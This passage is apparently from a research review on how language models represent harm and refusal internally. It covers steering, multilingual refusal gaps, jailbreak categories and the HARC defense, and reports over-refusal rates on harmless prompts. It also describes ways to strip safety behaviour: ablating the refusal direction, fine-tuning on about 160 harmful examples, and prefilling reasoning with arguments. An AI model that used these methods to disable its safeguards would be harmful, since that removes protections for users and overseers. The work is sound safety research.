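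Pushing along the refusal contrast itself worked in at most one of five cases. That contrast shows what a refusal looks like inside Sarvam, but it doesn't control refusal, unlike the direction Arditi and colleagues found in other models.

### A push towards refusal and a brake on it

Kompella and Mahajan then estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the refusal word. Nearly all of the net effect came from the last layer, where the experts pushed towards refusal (+9.5) and attention pushed against it almost as strongly (−8.9). They changed each part in turn and recorded how many answered harmful requests became refusals. They also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text:

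| Change in the last layer | Answered harmful requests that became refusals | Perplexity compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the attention output | 54% | 1.09 times |
| Cut the attention output to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 times |
| Double the experts' output | 50% (six prompts, degraded replies) | 2.16 times |
| Triple the shared expert's output | 0% | 23.7 times |
| Edit or remove selected attention heads | 0–3% | 0.94–1.01 times |

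Halving the attention output did little damage and made Sarvam refuse only one of 35 harmless prompts. Halving adds no push towards refusal, so some push was probably already present in many of the requests the model answered, and attention had been outweighing it. The rates in the table come from different sets of prompts, so small differences between them mean little.

In Qwen3 30B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model, a late expert layer also pushed towards refusal (+10.2) and an attention step pushed against it by the same amount (−10.2). The researchers ran this model without written reasoning, so the comparison doesn't test whether refusal builds up during generation.

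### Why refusals fail more often in some languages

One possible explanation is that, by layer 18 of Sarvam, harm is associated with different experts in English than in the Indian languages. At each layer, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use was most strongly correlated with harm in each language. They compared the English list with each Indian language's list by dividing the number of experts on both lists by the number on either. If two lists share six experts, for example, the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. The average overlap was 0.43 at layer 11 and had fallen to 0.03 by layer 18, about what would be expected by chance.

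If English and Hindi requests pass through different experts near the output, training that mostly teaches refusal in English might leave the experts used for Hindi largely unchanged. The researchers call this a candidate mechanism and did not test it by rerouting requests. Two lists of experts would also fail to overlap if harm barely affected which experts were chosen at layer 18 and each list were mostly noise. Sarvam also reasons mainly in Latin script even when the request is in an Indian language, so it isn't obvious why its later steps should depend so much on the language of the request.

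A larger comparison suggests another explanation, that the harm signal is present but too weak. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three chat models in 23 languages, grouped by how much web text exists in each. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the languages with the most text, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the group with the least, which included Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba.

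A harm direction computed from the best-represented languages separated harmful from harmless requests in the other languages too, with AUCs mostly above 0.85. But harmful requests in the least-represented languages scored lower along that direction. Suppose harmful requests score 6 in English and 3 in Khmer, harmless ones score 1 and −2, and the model refuses any request that scores above 4. The AUC is 1 in both languages, but the model refuses every harmful request in English and none in Khmer.

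Adding the harm direction restored many refusals, and languages with less web text needed more of it, as this explanation predicts. Aziz and colleagues then trained a classifier on activations and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language. They added the direction when the classifier detected harm and removed it otherwise. The models then refused 67.2% of harmful requests and 12.7% of harmless ones across the least-represented languages.

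The harmful requests that the models still answered show that the signal can fail at different points. In Gemma 2 9B, the classifier had labeled 93.7% of them harmless. In Qwen2.5 7B, it had correctly labeled 67.8% of them harmful and the researchers had added the direction, but the model answered anyway.

Aziz and colleagues computed their harm direction in much the same way as Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction, and removing the harm direction reduced refusals to nearly zero in Qwen. It may therefore carry a refusal signal as well as a harm signal. Aziz and colleagues also used harmless prompts that were easy to tell from the harmful ones.

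Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, compared easy harmless prompts with XSTest's, which resemble harmful requests. They trained probes on English activations and tested them on translations. In Qwen2.5 7B, the AUCs were:

| Language | Easy harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
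| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Poor translation probably doesn't explain the whole drop. By a standard measure, the Telugu translations were about as good as the Arabic and Vietnamese ones, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. The probes read the last token after the chat template, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations track refusal. Part of the drop could therefore come from a weaker refusal signal rather than weaker harm recognition.

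Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found even less in common between English and four African languages: Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They measured how much of the English difference between harmful and safe prompts, *r*<sub>en</sub>, also appeared in the difference for another language, *r*<sub>ℓ</sub>:

retained share = (*r*<sub>en</sub> · *r*<sub>ℓ</sub>) / (*r*<sub>en</sub> · *r*<sub>en</sub>)

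The share was below 10% for nearly every combination of language and model, and sometimes negative. The main exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at about 27%. These results conflict with Balani and Panda's. Their English probe worked almost perfectly on easy Swahili prompts in Qwen2.5, where Oppong and colleagues found a cosine close to zero. One reason may be that a few directions with very large values can dominate a raw cosine, whereas Balani and Panda rescaled each number in the activations before training their probes.

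The point where the signal is lost therefore seems to depend on the language. In Hindi, models can still recognize harm well, so failures to refuse probably come mostly from later steps. In Amharic, models may recognize harm poorly when the harmless prompts look dangerous. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) gives some evidence that the later steps matter too. Models refused more reliably in languages that shared more safety-related pathways with well-represented languages, and disabling the shared pathways reduced that reliability more in those languages.

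### Harm and refusal features meeting in attention

Steering shows that the harm signal influences the reply, but it doesn't show which components combine that signal with the refusal signal. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced such a combination in Claude 3.5 Haiku in a preliminary study of multiple-choice questions, published in *Circuits Updates*.

Claude answered 129 questions with two possible answers, both with and without a statement that the user intended to do harm. For example, a user might say they want to hurt a neighbor's dog and then ask which of two foods is poisonous to dogs. Claude answered every question correctly without the statements, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they were included. It withheld help by giving wrong answers instead of openly refusing.

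Guessing between two options would give 50% accuracy. If Claude had worked out the right answer and consistently chosen the other, its accuracy would have been close to zero. The result looks more like interference with how Claude chose an answer than a deliberate choice of the wrong one.

The researchers first checked whether the harmful statement changed which answer the model represented as true. A feature in Claude that is active on correct answers remained more active on the correct option than on the incorrect one in about 93% of cases. But when the prompt contained harmful intent, the attention heads that normally carry the correct option forward to the reply often attended more to the incorrect one. This rules out the possibility that the heads carry the correct option forward and a later step reverses it.

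An attention head decides how much to read from an earlier token by multiplying two vectors, a query from the current token and a key from the earlier one. If features with strengths *aᵢ* make up the query and features with strengths *bⱼ* make up the key, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ *aᵢbⱼ* (*qᵢ* · *kⱼ*)

Each pair can raise or lower the attention that a token receives. Goel and colleagues found that a query feature for needing an answer combined with the "correct answer" key feature to raise the score. A query feature that they call "refuse and redirect" combined with harm-detection key features to lower it. With made-up numbers, the two options might score as follows:

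| Pair of features | Correct option | Incorrect option |
|---|---|---|
| Needing an answer × correct answer | +3.0 | 0 |
| Refuse and redirect × harm detection | −3.5 | −0.3 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.3 |

The incorrect option now has the higher score, although the model still represents the other one as correct. Because the strengths multiply, the second row is zero unless the harm and refusal features are both active, so harm recognition affects the result here only when there is also a refusal signal.

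Steering supported this account. Reducing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%, and reducing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well. Increasing harm detection on the incorrect option restored accuracy to 81%, presumably because the model then avoided that option. But reducing one harm-detection feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answer. Goel and colleagues suggest that harm detection may be spread over more features and layers than the refusal feature, so removing one part leaves enough of the signal to affect the answer.

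The same refusal feature also interacted negatively with a feature for medical symptoms, and a similar pattern appeared when a user asked for a fake invoice. The mechanism may therefore contribute to ordinary refusals too, but the researchers tested its causal role only on the multiple-choice questions.

### Which steps carry harm and which write refusal

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) looked for a general division of labor between attention and MLP steps in 18 pairs of base and chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained harm probes on what each step adds to the residual stream. They also measured how much each step raises the probability of refusal words relative to compliance words, and whether the increase is larger for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

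On average across layers, harm was easier to read from attention than from MLP outputs in all 36 models, especially in the early layers. In all 18 chat models, MLP steps contributed more than attention to the extra push towards refusal on harmful prompts, and the largest contributions came late in the network. Altering earlier attention steps changed the final refusal reading. Resetting the later MLP outputs to their normal values removed much of this change, so the signal seems to pass from attention through the MLPs. Sarvam fits this pattern, since its experts take the place of MLPs.

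*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* reports a different division between MLPs and attention. MLP outputs pointed towards refusal about equally on harmful and harmless prompts, while several attention heads pointed towards refusal mainly on harmful ones. This suggests that MLPs supply a constant push towards refusal and attention adjusts it according to the request. One study compared each output with a refusal direction and the other estimated that output's effect on particular words, so an MLP step could look selective by one measure and constant by the other.

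Weng and colleagues also tracked six Qwen models as they reasoned. Harm remained readable throughout, but the MLPs' push towards refusal was weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped just before the first word of the answer. In Sarvam, by contrast, refusal seemed to build up during generation. Both findings could be true, because a model could accumulate reasons to refuse in its text and start producing words of refusal only when the answer begins.

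Refusal can fail in a model's later layers even when the model has registered the harm. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) studied models that skip some layers for some tokens to save computation. In one version of Llama 3 8B, which can skip only layers 17 to 32, the rate of harmful responses on a difficult test rose from 8.33% to 41.67%. Running or skipping a single later layer could change whether a reply was safe, even though harm was already detectable in earlier layers. Restoring a skipped layer sometimes made responses less safe, so refusal depends on which layers run as well as how many.

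### Failures of recognition and failures of refusal

The same harmful reply can follow from a failure to recognize harm or from a failure to act on it. To tell these apart, Chua and colleagues measured how far successful jailbreaks moved activations along the harmfulness and refusal directions. At layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, three broad types of attack left different patterns:

| Type of attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals during the reply |
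|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | High | Low | Both high |
| Rewording | Lower than for harmless requests | High | Both high |
| Disguise | Low | Low | Both moderate |

Role-play attacks left recognition intact and lowered the refusal signal. Disguised requests looked harmless on both measures, so the harm signal never reached a refusal gate. Puzzlingly, the model complied with reworded requests even though its refusal signal was high. A high value along the refusal direction at this layer evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal.

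Weng and colleagues, using their own measures, similarly found that some attacks lowered both recognition of harm and the push towards refusal, while others left more of the recognition in place. Harmless requests that the models refused had higher harm readings than harmless requests they answered, but lower readings than openly harmful requests. Some over-refusals therefore look like partial errors of recognition.

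The researchers used both measures to decide whether to add a reminder to a prompt and whether the reminder should encourage safety, helpfulness or both. The average error rate across jailbreaks, ordinary harmless requests and harmless requests prone to over-refusal was 30.3% with both measures, 38.1% with only the recognition measure and 35.0% with only the refusal measure. Each measure therefore seems to provide some information that the other lacks.

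### Recognition that returns during the reply

Chua and colleagues also measured harm and refusal while the model was writing its reply. Both signals rose to about the level seen in ordinary harmful replies for role-play and reworded requests, but rose less for disguised requests. The model therefore registered harm in what it wrote, even when it had not done so in the request.

By the time the signal recovers, the reply itself contains harmful text, so the model may be recognizing its own words rather than what the user wanted. The researchers also measured each type of attack at the token where its signal was strongest, which makes the recovery look larger than an average over the reply would.

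The refusal signal also rose, but the model kept complying. Chua and colleagues suggest that the signal arrives after the prompt has set the direction of the reply. Sarvam shows that a strong, repeated harm signal during generation can still change the outcome, so the natural signal may be too weak as well as too late.

### Training the two signals to rise together

Chua and colleagues propose a remedy called HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling). It adds about 1% more weights to the model and fine-tunes them so that harmful requests activate both directions and harmless requests activate neither.

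At each selected layer, let *p*<sub>harm</sub> be the cosine between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction. Let *p*<sub>ref</sub> be the cosine between the activation at the post-instruction token and the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, the loss is

*L*<sub>harmful</sub> = max(0, *m* − *p*<sub>harm</sub>) + max(0, *m* − *p*<sub>ref</sub>)

where *m* is 0.5. In words, the model pays a penalty for each cosine that falls short of 0.5, and the penalty equals the shortfall. For a harmless prompt, it pays for any positive cosine:

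*L*<sub>harmless</sub> = max(0, *p*<sub>harm</sub>) + max(0, *p*<sub>ref</sub>)

A harmful request with *p*<sub>harm</sub> = 0.6 and *p*<sub>ref</sub> = 0.1 has a loss of 0 + 0.4 = 0.4. The harm signal is already high enough, so training only has to raise the refusal signal. If both values are 0.1, the loss is 0.8 and training has to raise both signals.

HARC applies the same loss to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply, using directions computed from replies. The total loss is

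*L* = *L*<sub>prompt</sub> + *L*<sub>reply</sub> + 10 *L*<sub>KL</sub> + *L*<sub>refusal text</sub>

The third term penalizes changes in the model's word probabilities on harmless prompts, and its large weight helps preserve the model's other abilities. The last term trains the model to write refusals to harmful prompts. Because training changes the activations, the researchers recompute the directions every 200 steps and blend the new ones with the old.

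They apply the loss at layers where the harmfulness and refusal directions are dissimilar but each resembles its counterpart in the reply. In Llama, these were layers 25 to 28. After training, the two directions were more similar in those layers and the ones that followed.

The loss adds separate penalties for the two signals, so despite the name, nothing in it makes one depend on the other. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling is indirect. A better test of whether recognition now drives refusal would be to remove the harmfulness direction after training and check whether refusals disappear.

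### What the training achieved

HARC reduced the average attack score by a factor of 4.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 in Qwen2.5 7B. The score comes from a judge model that rates replies from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.43 therefore doesn't mean that 43% of attacks succeeded. The researchers measured over-refusal on two sets of harmless prompts, XSTest and CoCoNot:

| Model | Attack score | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on CoCoNot |
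|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.430 → 0.092 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.632 → 0.133 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.618 → 0.064 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.523 → 0.148 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% |

The smaller models mostly refused fewer harmless requests after training, but both larger models refused more. Average scores on tests of general ability hardly changed for the smaller models and Llama 70B, but fell slightly for Qwen 72B.

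To find out which parts of the loss mattered, Chua and colleagues trained the smaller models with some terms left out. The attack scores here are averages over three types of attack instead of four:

| Training | Llama attack score | Llama XSTest refusals | Qwen attack score | Qwen XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 10.9% | 0.631 | 9.1% |
| Refusal text only | 0.180 | 23.9% | 0.312 | 33.9% |
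| Refusal text and KL term | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
| Both, plus prompt loss | 0.120 | 3.9% | 0.147 | 5.7% |
| Both, plus reply loss | 0.113 | 7.8% | 0.217 | 10.4% |
| Full HARC | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

Adding either the prompt loss or the reply loss roughly halved the attack scores, so training on the two directions does more than ordinary refusal training. Using both losses reduced over-refusals but gave no further protection, and in Qwen the prompt loss alone protected better. The harm signal that returns during the reply therefore matters less to HARC's protection than the analysis of jailbreaks might suggest.

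Disguised requests remained the hardest to stop. HARC reduced their attack score only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama 8B and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen 7B. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC strengthens an existing harm signal, and these requests produce very little. They also took the harmful and harmless prompts for HARC's directions from different datasets, so the harmfulness direction may partly reflect differences in style.

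Someone with access to the weights can undo the training. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples returned Llama 8B to its original behavior, whereas a rival method that changes activations more broadly held up until about 400. The earlier finding that harm signals survive such fine-tuning suggests that the attacker mainly breaks the link between those signals and refusal. The researchers did not test attacks designed to defeat HARC.

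### What a single cosine can show

Most of these studies report a low cosine between harm and refusal, but they computed it in different ways:

| Study | Model | What the researchers compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kompella and Mahajan | Sarvam-30B | Harm in the prompt and the refusal contrast at the verdict | At most 0.10 at any layer |
| Chua and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Harm and refusal in the prompt | 0.05–0.17 at most layers |
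| Chua and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Harm and refusal in the reply | 0.45 at layer 12, 0.27 at layer 27 |
| Reblitz-Richardson | GPT-OSS | Harm at the end of the request and refusal further on | 0.16 |

The pattern across layers also differs between models. In the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's harm and refusal directions are most alike near the middle of the network. In Qwen2.5 7B, their similarity rises only slightly there and more sharply at the last layer. In Sarvam, they stay nearly perpendicular throughout, with a slight rise in similarity at the end. A researcher who measured only layer 12 could conclude that harm and refusal are closely linked in Llama and almost unrelated in Sarvam, but the two models would look much more alike in the late layers.

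The GPT-OSS value comes from Reblitz-Richardson, who also found that the average harm readings there for harmful and harmless requests were about five standard deviations apart. So a low cosine with refusal does not necessarily mean that the harm signal is weak.

The choice of examples can matter as much as the choice of layer. Joad and colleagues computed one refusal direction by subtracting answered harmless requests from refused harmful ones, and another by subtracting answered harmless requests from refused harmless ones. The cosine between the two directions was only about 0.10. Sampling error can't explain this, because directions computed from small random samples of the same contrast had an average cosine of 0.96 with the direction computed from the full set. So a cosine of 0.10 between harm and refusal is no lower than the cosine between two reasonable measurements of refusal.

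A higher cosine similarity wouldn't show that harm and refusal are one signal either. Separate components could compute the two and still produce the overlap that Chua and colleagues found in Qwen's replies, if the model usually registers harm when it refuses.

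## What pretraining supplies and what safety training adds

Harm recognition and refusal may also come from different stages of training. If a base model can already tell harmful text from harmless text, safety training only has to connect that ability to a refusal. Reblitz-Richardson examined this by tracking OLMo-3 7B's internal directions through training, then tested what the finished model's refusal signal depends on.

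### Moral content across 25 checkpoints

Reblitz-Richardson began with moral content in general, which is broader than harm, using three datasets of morally loaded and neutral texts. In a typical pair, a driver stops to help a fallen cyclist in the moral text and slows down behind a cyclist at a traffic light in the neutral one. Subtracting the average activation for neutral texts from the average for moral texts gave one direction per dataset. The three directions were related but distinct. Together they define a three-dimensional moral subspace, the set of all activation patterns that can be formed by adding multiples of the three.

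The subspace was already close to its final pretrained orientation early in pretraining. Their cosine similarity was 0.869 after 1,000 steps and later rose to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, which lowered the similarity to 0.757. The later stages of post-training left it in that orientation.

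The refusal direction, by contrast, has only a weak forerunner in the base model. Reblitz-Richardson computed the refusal direction at the template token where the finished model commits to a reply, and computed a candidate forerunner in the base model by contrasting harmful and harmless requests. The cosine between the two was only 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees, though that is roughly twice what unrelated directions with a realistic spread would reach. Noise doesn't explain the low value, because directions computed from random halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly. The forerunner also came no closer to the final direction over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, where the cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

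The contrast between 0.999 and 0.155 exaggerates the difference, because the higher figure covers only pretraining and the lower one also covers post-training. Across post-training, the moral subspace has a cosine of 0.757 with its earlier form, still far above 0.155. The two measurements also use different tokens. Reblitz-Richardson read moral content from the words of a text and refusal from a template token. A base model has seen few chat templates, if any, so some of the gap may come from its unfamiliarity with the format.

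Post-training also produces a refusal direction along which activations vary less than along at least 90% of comparable random directions. In the base model, variation along the precursor to this direction is fairly ordinary. A signal along a direction with so little variation is easy to remove without disturbing much else, which fits the earlier finding that deleting one direction can stop a model from refusing.

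### The same pattern in other models

Other researchers have found that post-training changes the representation of refusal more than other representations. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and chat versions of several models. For each version, they computed a truthfulness direction from true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in. In Llama 3.1 8B, the base model's direction flipped the chat model's true-or-false answers about as well as the chat model's own.

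The base model's refusal direction transferred badly. Du and colleagues removed each direction while the chat model answered harmful requests, and added it while the model answered harmless ones:

| Direction taken from | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No direction | 98% | 0% |
| The chat model itself | 1% | 100% |
| A version with supervised fine-tuning only | 36% | 98% |
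| The base model | 95% | 8% |

Adding the base direction to the supervised fine-tuned version made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, but removing the direction didn't change how often that version refused harmful ones. The base model refused 21% of harmful requests, and adding its own direction raised its refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%. So a base model can refuse, perhaps because its training text contains refusals, but refusal in the chat model seems to depend mostly on a different direction.

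*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compared a series of released OLMo checkpoints and found no working refusal direction in the base model, but found one after supervised fine-tuning. The direction's orientation changed little through the later stages, though its effect on refusal grew. The stages differ in data as well as method, so the comparison can't show which part of the fine-tuning created the direction.

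### Swapping parts of activations between matched requests

A direction can be new and still depend on old information. To find out what the refusal signal in OLMo-3 depends on, Reblitz-Richardson used an interchange test, which works as follows:

1. Take two matched requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help handling the employer's funds honestly.
2. Run both and save the activations that feed the template token where the model commits to a reply.
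3. Run the harmful request again with the harmless request's activations in place of its own, and measure how far the activation moves along the refusal direction. This is the full effect.
4. Repeat the swap for only a slice of the activations, and divide the new change by the full effect.

If *P* is the operation that keeps only the part of a vector inside the chosen slice, the partial swap amounts to

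*x′* = *x*<sub>harmful</sub> + *P*(*x*<sub>harmless</sub> − *x*<sub>harmful</sub>)

and the share of the effect that transfers is

*R* = (change from swapping the slice) / (change from swapping everything)

The same procedure works for moral judgment. It measures where an activation falls along a direction that separates activations before an approving verdict from those before a disapproving one.

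In a made-up example, each activation has three numbers, for harm, unfairness and everything else. The embezzlement request is (5, 3, 4) and the matching honest request is (1, 0, 0). The refusal reading is the first number plus twice the third, and the judgment reading is the first plus twice the second.

| Part swapped | Fall in refusal reading | Fall in judgment reading |
|---|---|---|
| All three numbers | 12 (100%) | 10 (100%) |
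| Harm only | 4 (33%) | 4 (40%) |
| Harm and unfairness | 4 (33%) | 10 (100%) |

Adding unfairness to the slice moves judgment further but has no effect on refusal, because the refusal reading doesn't include unfairness.

Reblitz-Richardson did this with slices made of the 1, 3, 8 and 16 directions along which moral and neutral texts differ most:

| Slice swapped | Share of refusal effect | Share of judgment effect |
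|---|---|---|
| 1 moral direction | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 moral directions | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 moral directions | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 moral directions | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| The harm direction alone | 0.33 | – |

Random slices transferred almost nothing. The effect on judgment kept growing with the size of the slice, while the effect on refusal leveled off at about what the single harm direction produces alone. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm and only a little on the other moral content the model uses to judge an action. Swapping the three-dimensional moral subspace with harm removed still moved refusal about half as much, but that effect was too small for the test to detect reliably.

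### How far the swap supports the conclusion

The refusal results rest on 42 pairs of requests, 23 from an original run and 19 from a replication. Refusal levelled off in both runs, which is some reassurance. But in the one direct comparison with a margin of error, judgment exceeded refusal by 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson had calculated in advance that resolving the gap would take about 140 pairs. The judgment figures also come from one set of pairs shared by both runs, so the replication tested only refusal.

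The gap between judgment and refusal also depends on the layer. At layer 16, which the table uses, the gap is 0.42 with the widest slice. At layer 12 of the same model, refusal transfers 0.43 and judgment 0.53, a gap of only 0.10.

These tests shifted an internal reading, but such readings rarely lead OLMo-3 to refuse this kind of request. Reblitz-Richardson wrote a series of similar, increasingly harmful requests, from help with a monthly budget, through splitting cash deposits to avoid a reporting threshold, to laundering the proceeds of a crime. The model refused even the most harmful requests only about 17% of the time. This low rate is consistent with a gate that responds to obvious signs of harm and not to the user's intent, but it also means that the causal result comes from a model that often doesn't refuse.

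The largest gap in the account is that no one has identified the source of most of the refusal effect. The 16 moral directions transfer 24% of the effect and the harm direction transfers 33%, so about two thirds or more comes from something else in the activations. This remainder, the "everything else" of the made-up example, could include the topic of a request, its wording, or facts about what the request would lead to. The test is therefore better evidence that refusal makes little use of general moral content than that refusal depends only on harm.

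Tracing the refusal signal back to its sources didn't fill this gap. MLP steps supplied 38% of the signal, and many attention heads supplied the rest. The largest head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' contribution, and it took 67 heads to reach 80% of that contribution. None of the top ten heads clearly carried harm or moral content.

### Moral judgment after refusal is gone

If refusal makes little use of moral content, removing refusal should leave moral judgment intact. Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3's weights at one layer, and the refusal rate on a mixed set of borderline and harmful requests fell from 25% to zero. The model's accuracy on 48 forced choices about right and wrong fell from 0.75 to 0.73, a difference of one scenario.

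A comparison across three models gave a less uniform picture:

| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | Accuracy on moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 57.5% → 0% | 0.75 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% → 0% | 0.875 → 0.812 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% → 47.5% | 0.75 → 0.604 |

In Llama, the same edit only halved refusals, and the model lost seven of its 36 correct judgments. Removing random directions of the same size hardly affected its accuracy. At half strength, the edit reduced accuracy by 0.083 while the model still refused 90% of harmful requests, so accuracy fell before refusals did.

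In another experiment on OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson left the weights unchanged and subtracted the refusal direction from the activations at layer 16 while the model responded to 100 harmful requests. Refusals rose from 62 to 78. The model newly refused 33 requests and newly answered 17, all in coherent text. Evidently, a direction that controls refusal when deleted from the weights can have a quite different effect when subtracted at a single layer.

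Subtracting the judgment direction raised refusals from 62 to 74, and every changed decision went from answering to refusing. Subtracting five random directions changed no decisions. Moral judgment may therefore influence refusal in OLMo-3, unless the judgment direction lies close to something else that affects refusal. Reblitz-Richardson does not settle which explanation is correct. Subtracting the judgment direction also did not reduce the model's accuracy at moral judgment (0.758, against 0.742 before). The model can apparently judge without that direction, so movement along it is an uncertain measure of judgment in the interchange test.

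### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

The interchange test gave different results in the other models:

| Model and layer | Share of refusal effect | Share of judgment effect | Harm direction alone, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 | about 0.66 | 0.38 |

Refusal in Llama depends on moral content as broadly as judgment does, which would explain why removing refusal damaged its judgment. A broader sense of harm doesn't account for this, since four directions built from requests of rising severity captured no more of the moral content behind Llama's refusals than four built from differences in sentiment. In Qwen, refusal depends on more than the harm direction, but 19 pairs are too few to tell whether the gap between refusal and judgment is real.

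Two directions can be nearly orthogonal and still draw on the same information. In Llama, the refusal and judgment directions have a cosine of 0.08, slightly lower than OLMo-3's 0.10, yet Llama's refusals depend heavily on the content that judgment uses.

The models also differ in how early the decision to refuse seems to become fixed. In Llama, swapping out the harmful content lowered the refusal reading at layers 8, 12 and 14 but not at layer 16, so the decision seems to be fixed by then. In OLMo-3, the swap still lowered it at layer 16. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the decision may be fixed earlier in models whose refusals use more moral content, but the few models tested also differ in family, size and training.

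The evidence for GPT-OSS, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, is correlational. During the reasoning, its refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace. At the end of the request, the similarity between the refusal and harm directions was 0.977, but both directions there come from largely the same prompts, so they could hardly have differed.

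Arguments easily changed whether GPT-OSS refused. When Reblitz-Richardson started the model's reasoning with a passage arguing that a harmless request was dangerous, it refused all seven such requests. When the passage argued that a harmful request was legitimate, the model answered six of ten, and five of ten in a repeat. The best single direction for removing refusals reversed only 4% of them while keeping the text coherent.

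Reblitz-Richardson also repeated the reply inversion task, in which a model answers whether a request is harmful instead of carrying it out. Adding the harm direction reversed 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 23% in the first test. A stricter test matched the size of the added vector and compared it with random directions. In that test, the harm direction reversed no answers and shifted them slightly towards "safe". Zhao and colleagues' result for earlier Llama models may still hold, but this attempt to extend it succeeded in only one of two models.

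### Probes that work on an untrained network

OLMo-3's training history shows that the model represented moral content before safety training. It doesn't directly show the same for harm, because the harm direction lies partly outside the moral subspace (about 85% of it in GPT-OSS). The evidence from this history also relies partly on a probe that separated moral from neutral text with 100% accuracy at all 25 checkpoints. Because the probe's accuracy never changed, it can't show when the ability developed, and a probe that succeeds so early may be detecting vocabulary.

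Maruyama and Pace show how serious this problem can be. They followed harm directions through 39 checkpoints of the same 7B model, starting with the randomly initialized network. They used seven categories of harmful prompt, including violence, privacy violation and financial crime, with 1,000 training examples of each. For every checkpoint and category, they computed the direction at layer 15 as the difference between the mean activations for harmful prompts and for ordinary harmless instructions.

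These directions ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones with AUCs of about 0.9 or more even in the untrained network, which has learned nothing about harm. An untrained network still assigns each word its own vector, so a probe can learn which vectors appear mostly in harmful prompts.

Maruyama and Pace then had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different words with the same meaning. Early AUCs fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories but stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy, again with no training. Only one set of harmless prompts gave roughly the expected curve, with AUCs near chance in the untrained network and rising gradually through training. Wang and colleagues had made that set by replacing the harmful content of real requests while keeping their structure. When the harmless prompts were also rephrased, the high early scores returned, because sentence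 structure now distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Reblitz-Richardson checked whether the moral directions depended on exact wording and found that they classified paraphrased texts as accurately as the originals. That rules out memorized sentences but not a general moral vocabulary, since a paraphrase of a story about stealing will probably still contain some word for theft. The early cosine of 0.869 has the same weakness. Maruyama and Pace's checkpoints run to 900,000 steps in the first stage of pretraining, so step 1,000 is only about 0.1% of the way through that stage. A direction that has nearly formed by then could easily consist mostly of word meanings.

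### Harm directions that later models can use

Steering is a better test of when the model's representation of harm can affect its behavior, because a direction made of vocabulary cues may not change what the model does. Maruyama and Pace took directions from six points in training and added them to the finished chat model, which refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts. Directions from the earliest checkpoints either garbled the text or had no reliable effect on refusal. From about step 100,000, they changed refusal rates predictably but modestly. Directions from any stage of post-training had a much stronger effect and could produce many refusals even when added at low strength.

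Maruyama and Pace report a similar turning point in an appendix to an earlier draft. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 separated harmful from harmless prompts throughout pretraining but did much worse after post-training. Directions from about step 80,000 onwards still worked in the finished model, and the finished model's directions worked on checkpoints as far back as about that step. These tests used the easy prompts that can be told apart by vocabulary, so the agreement with the steering results is more informative than the scores.

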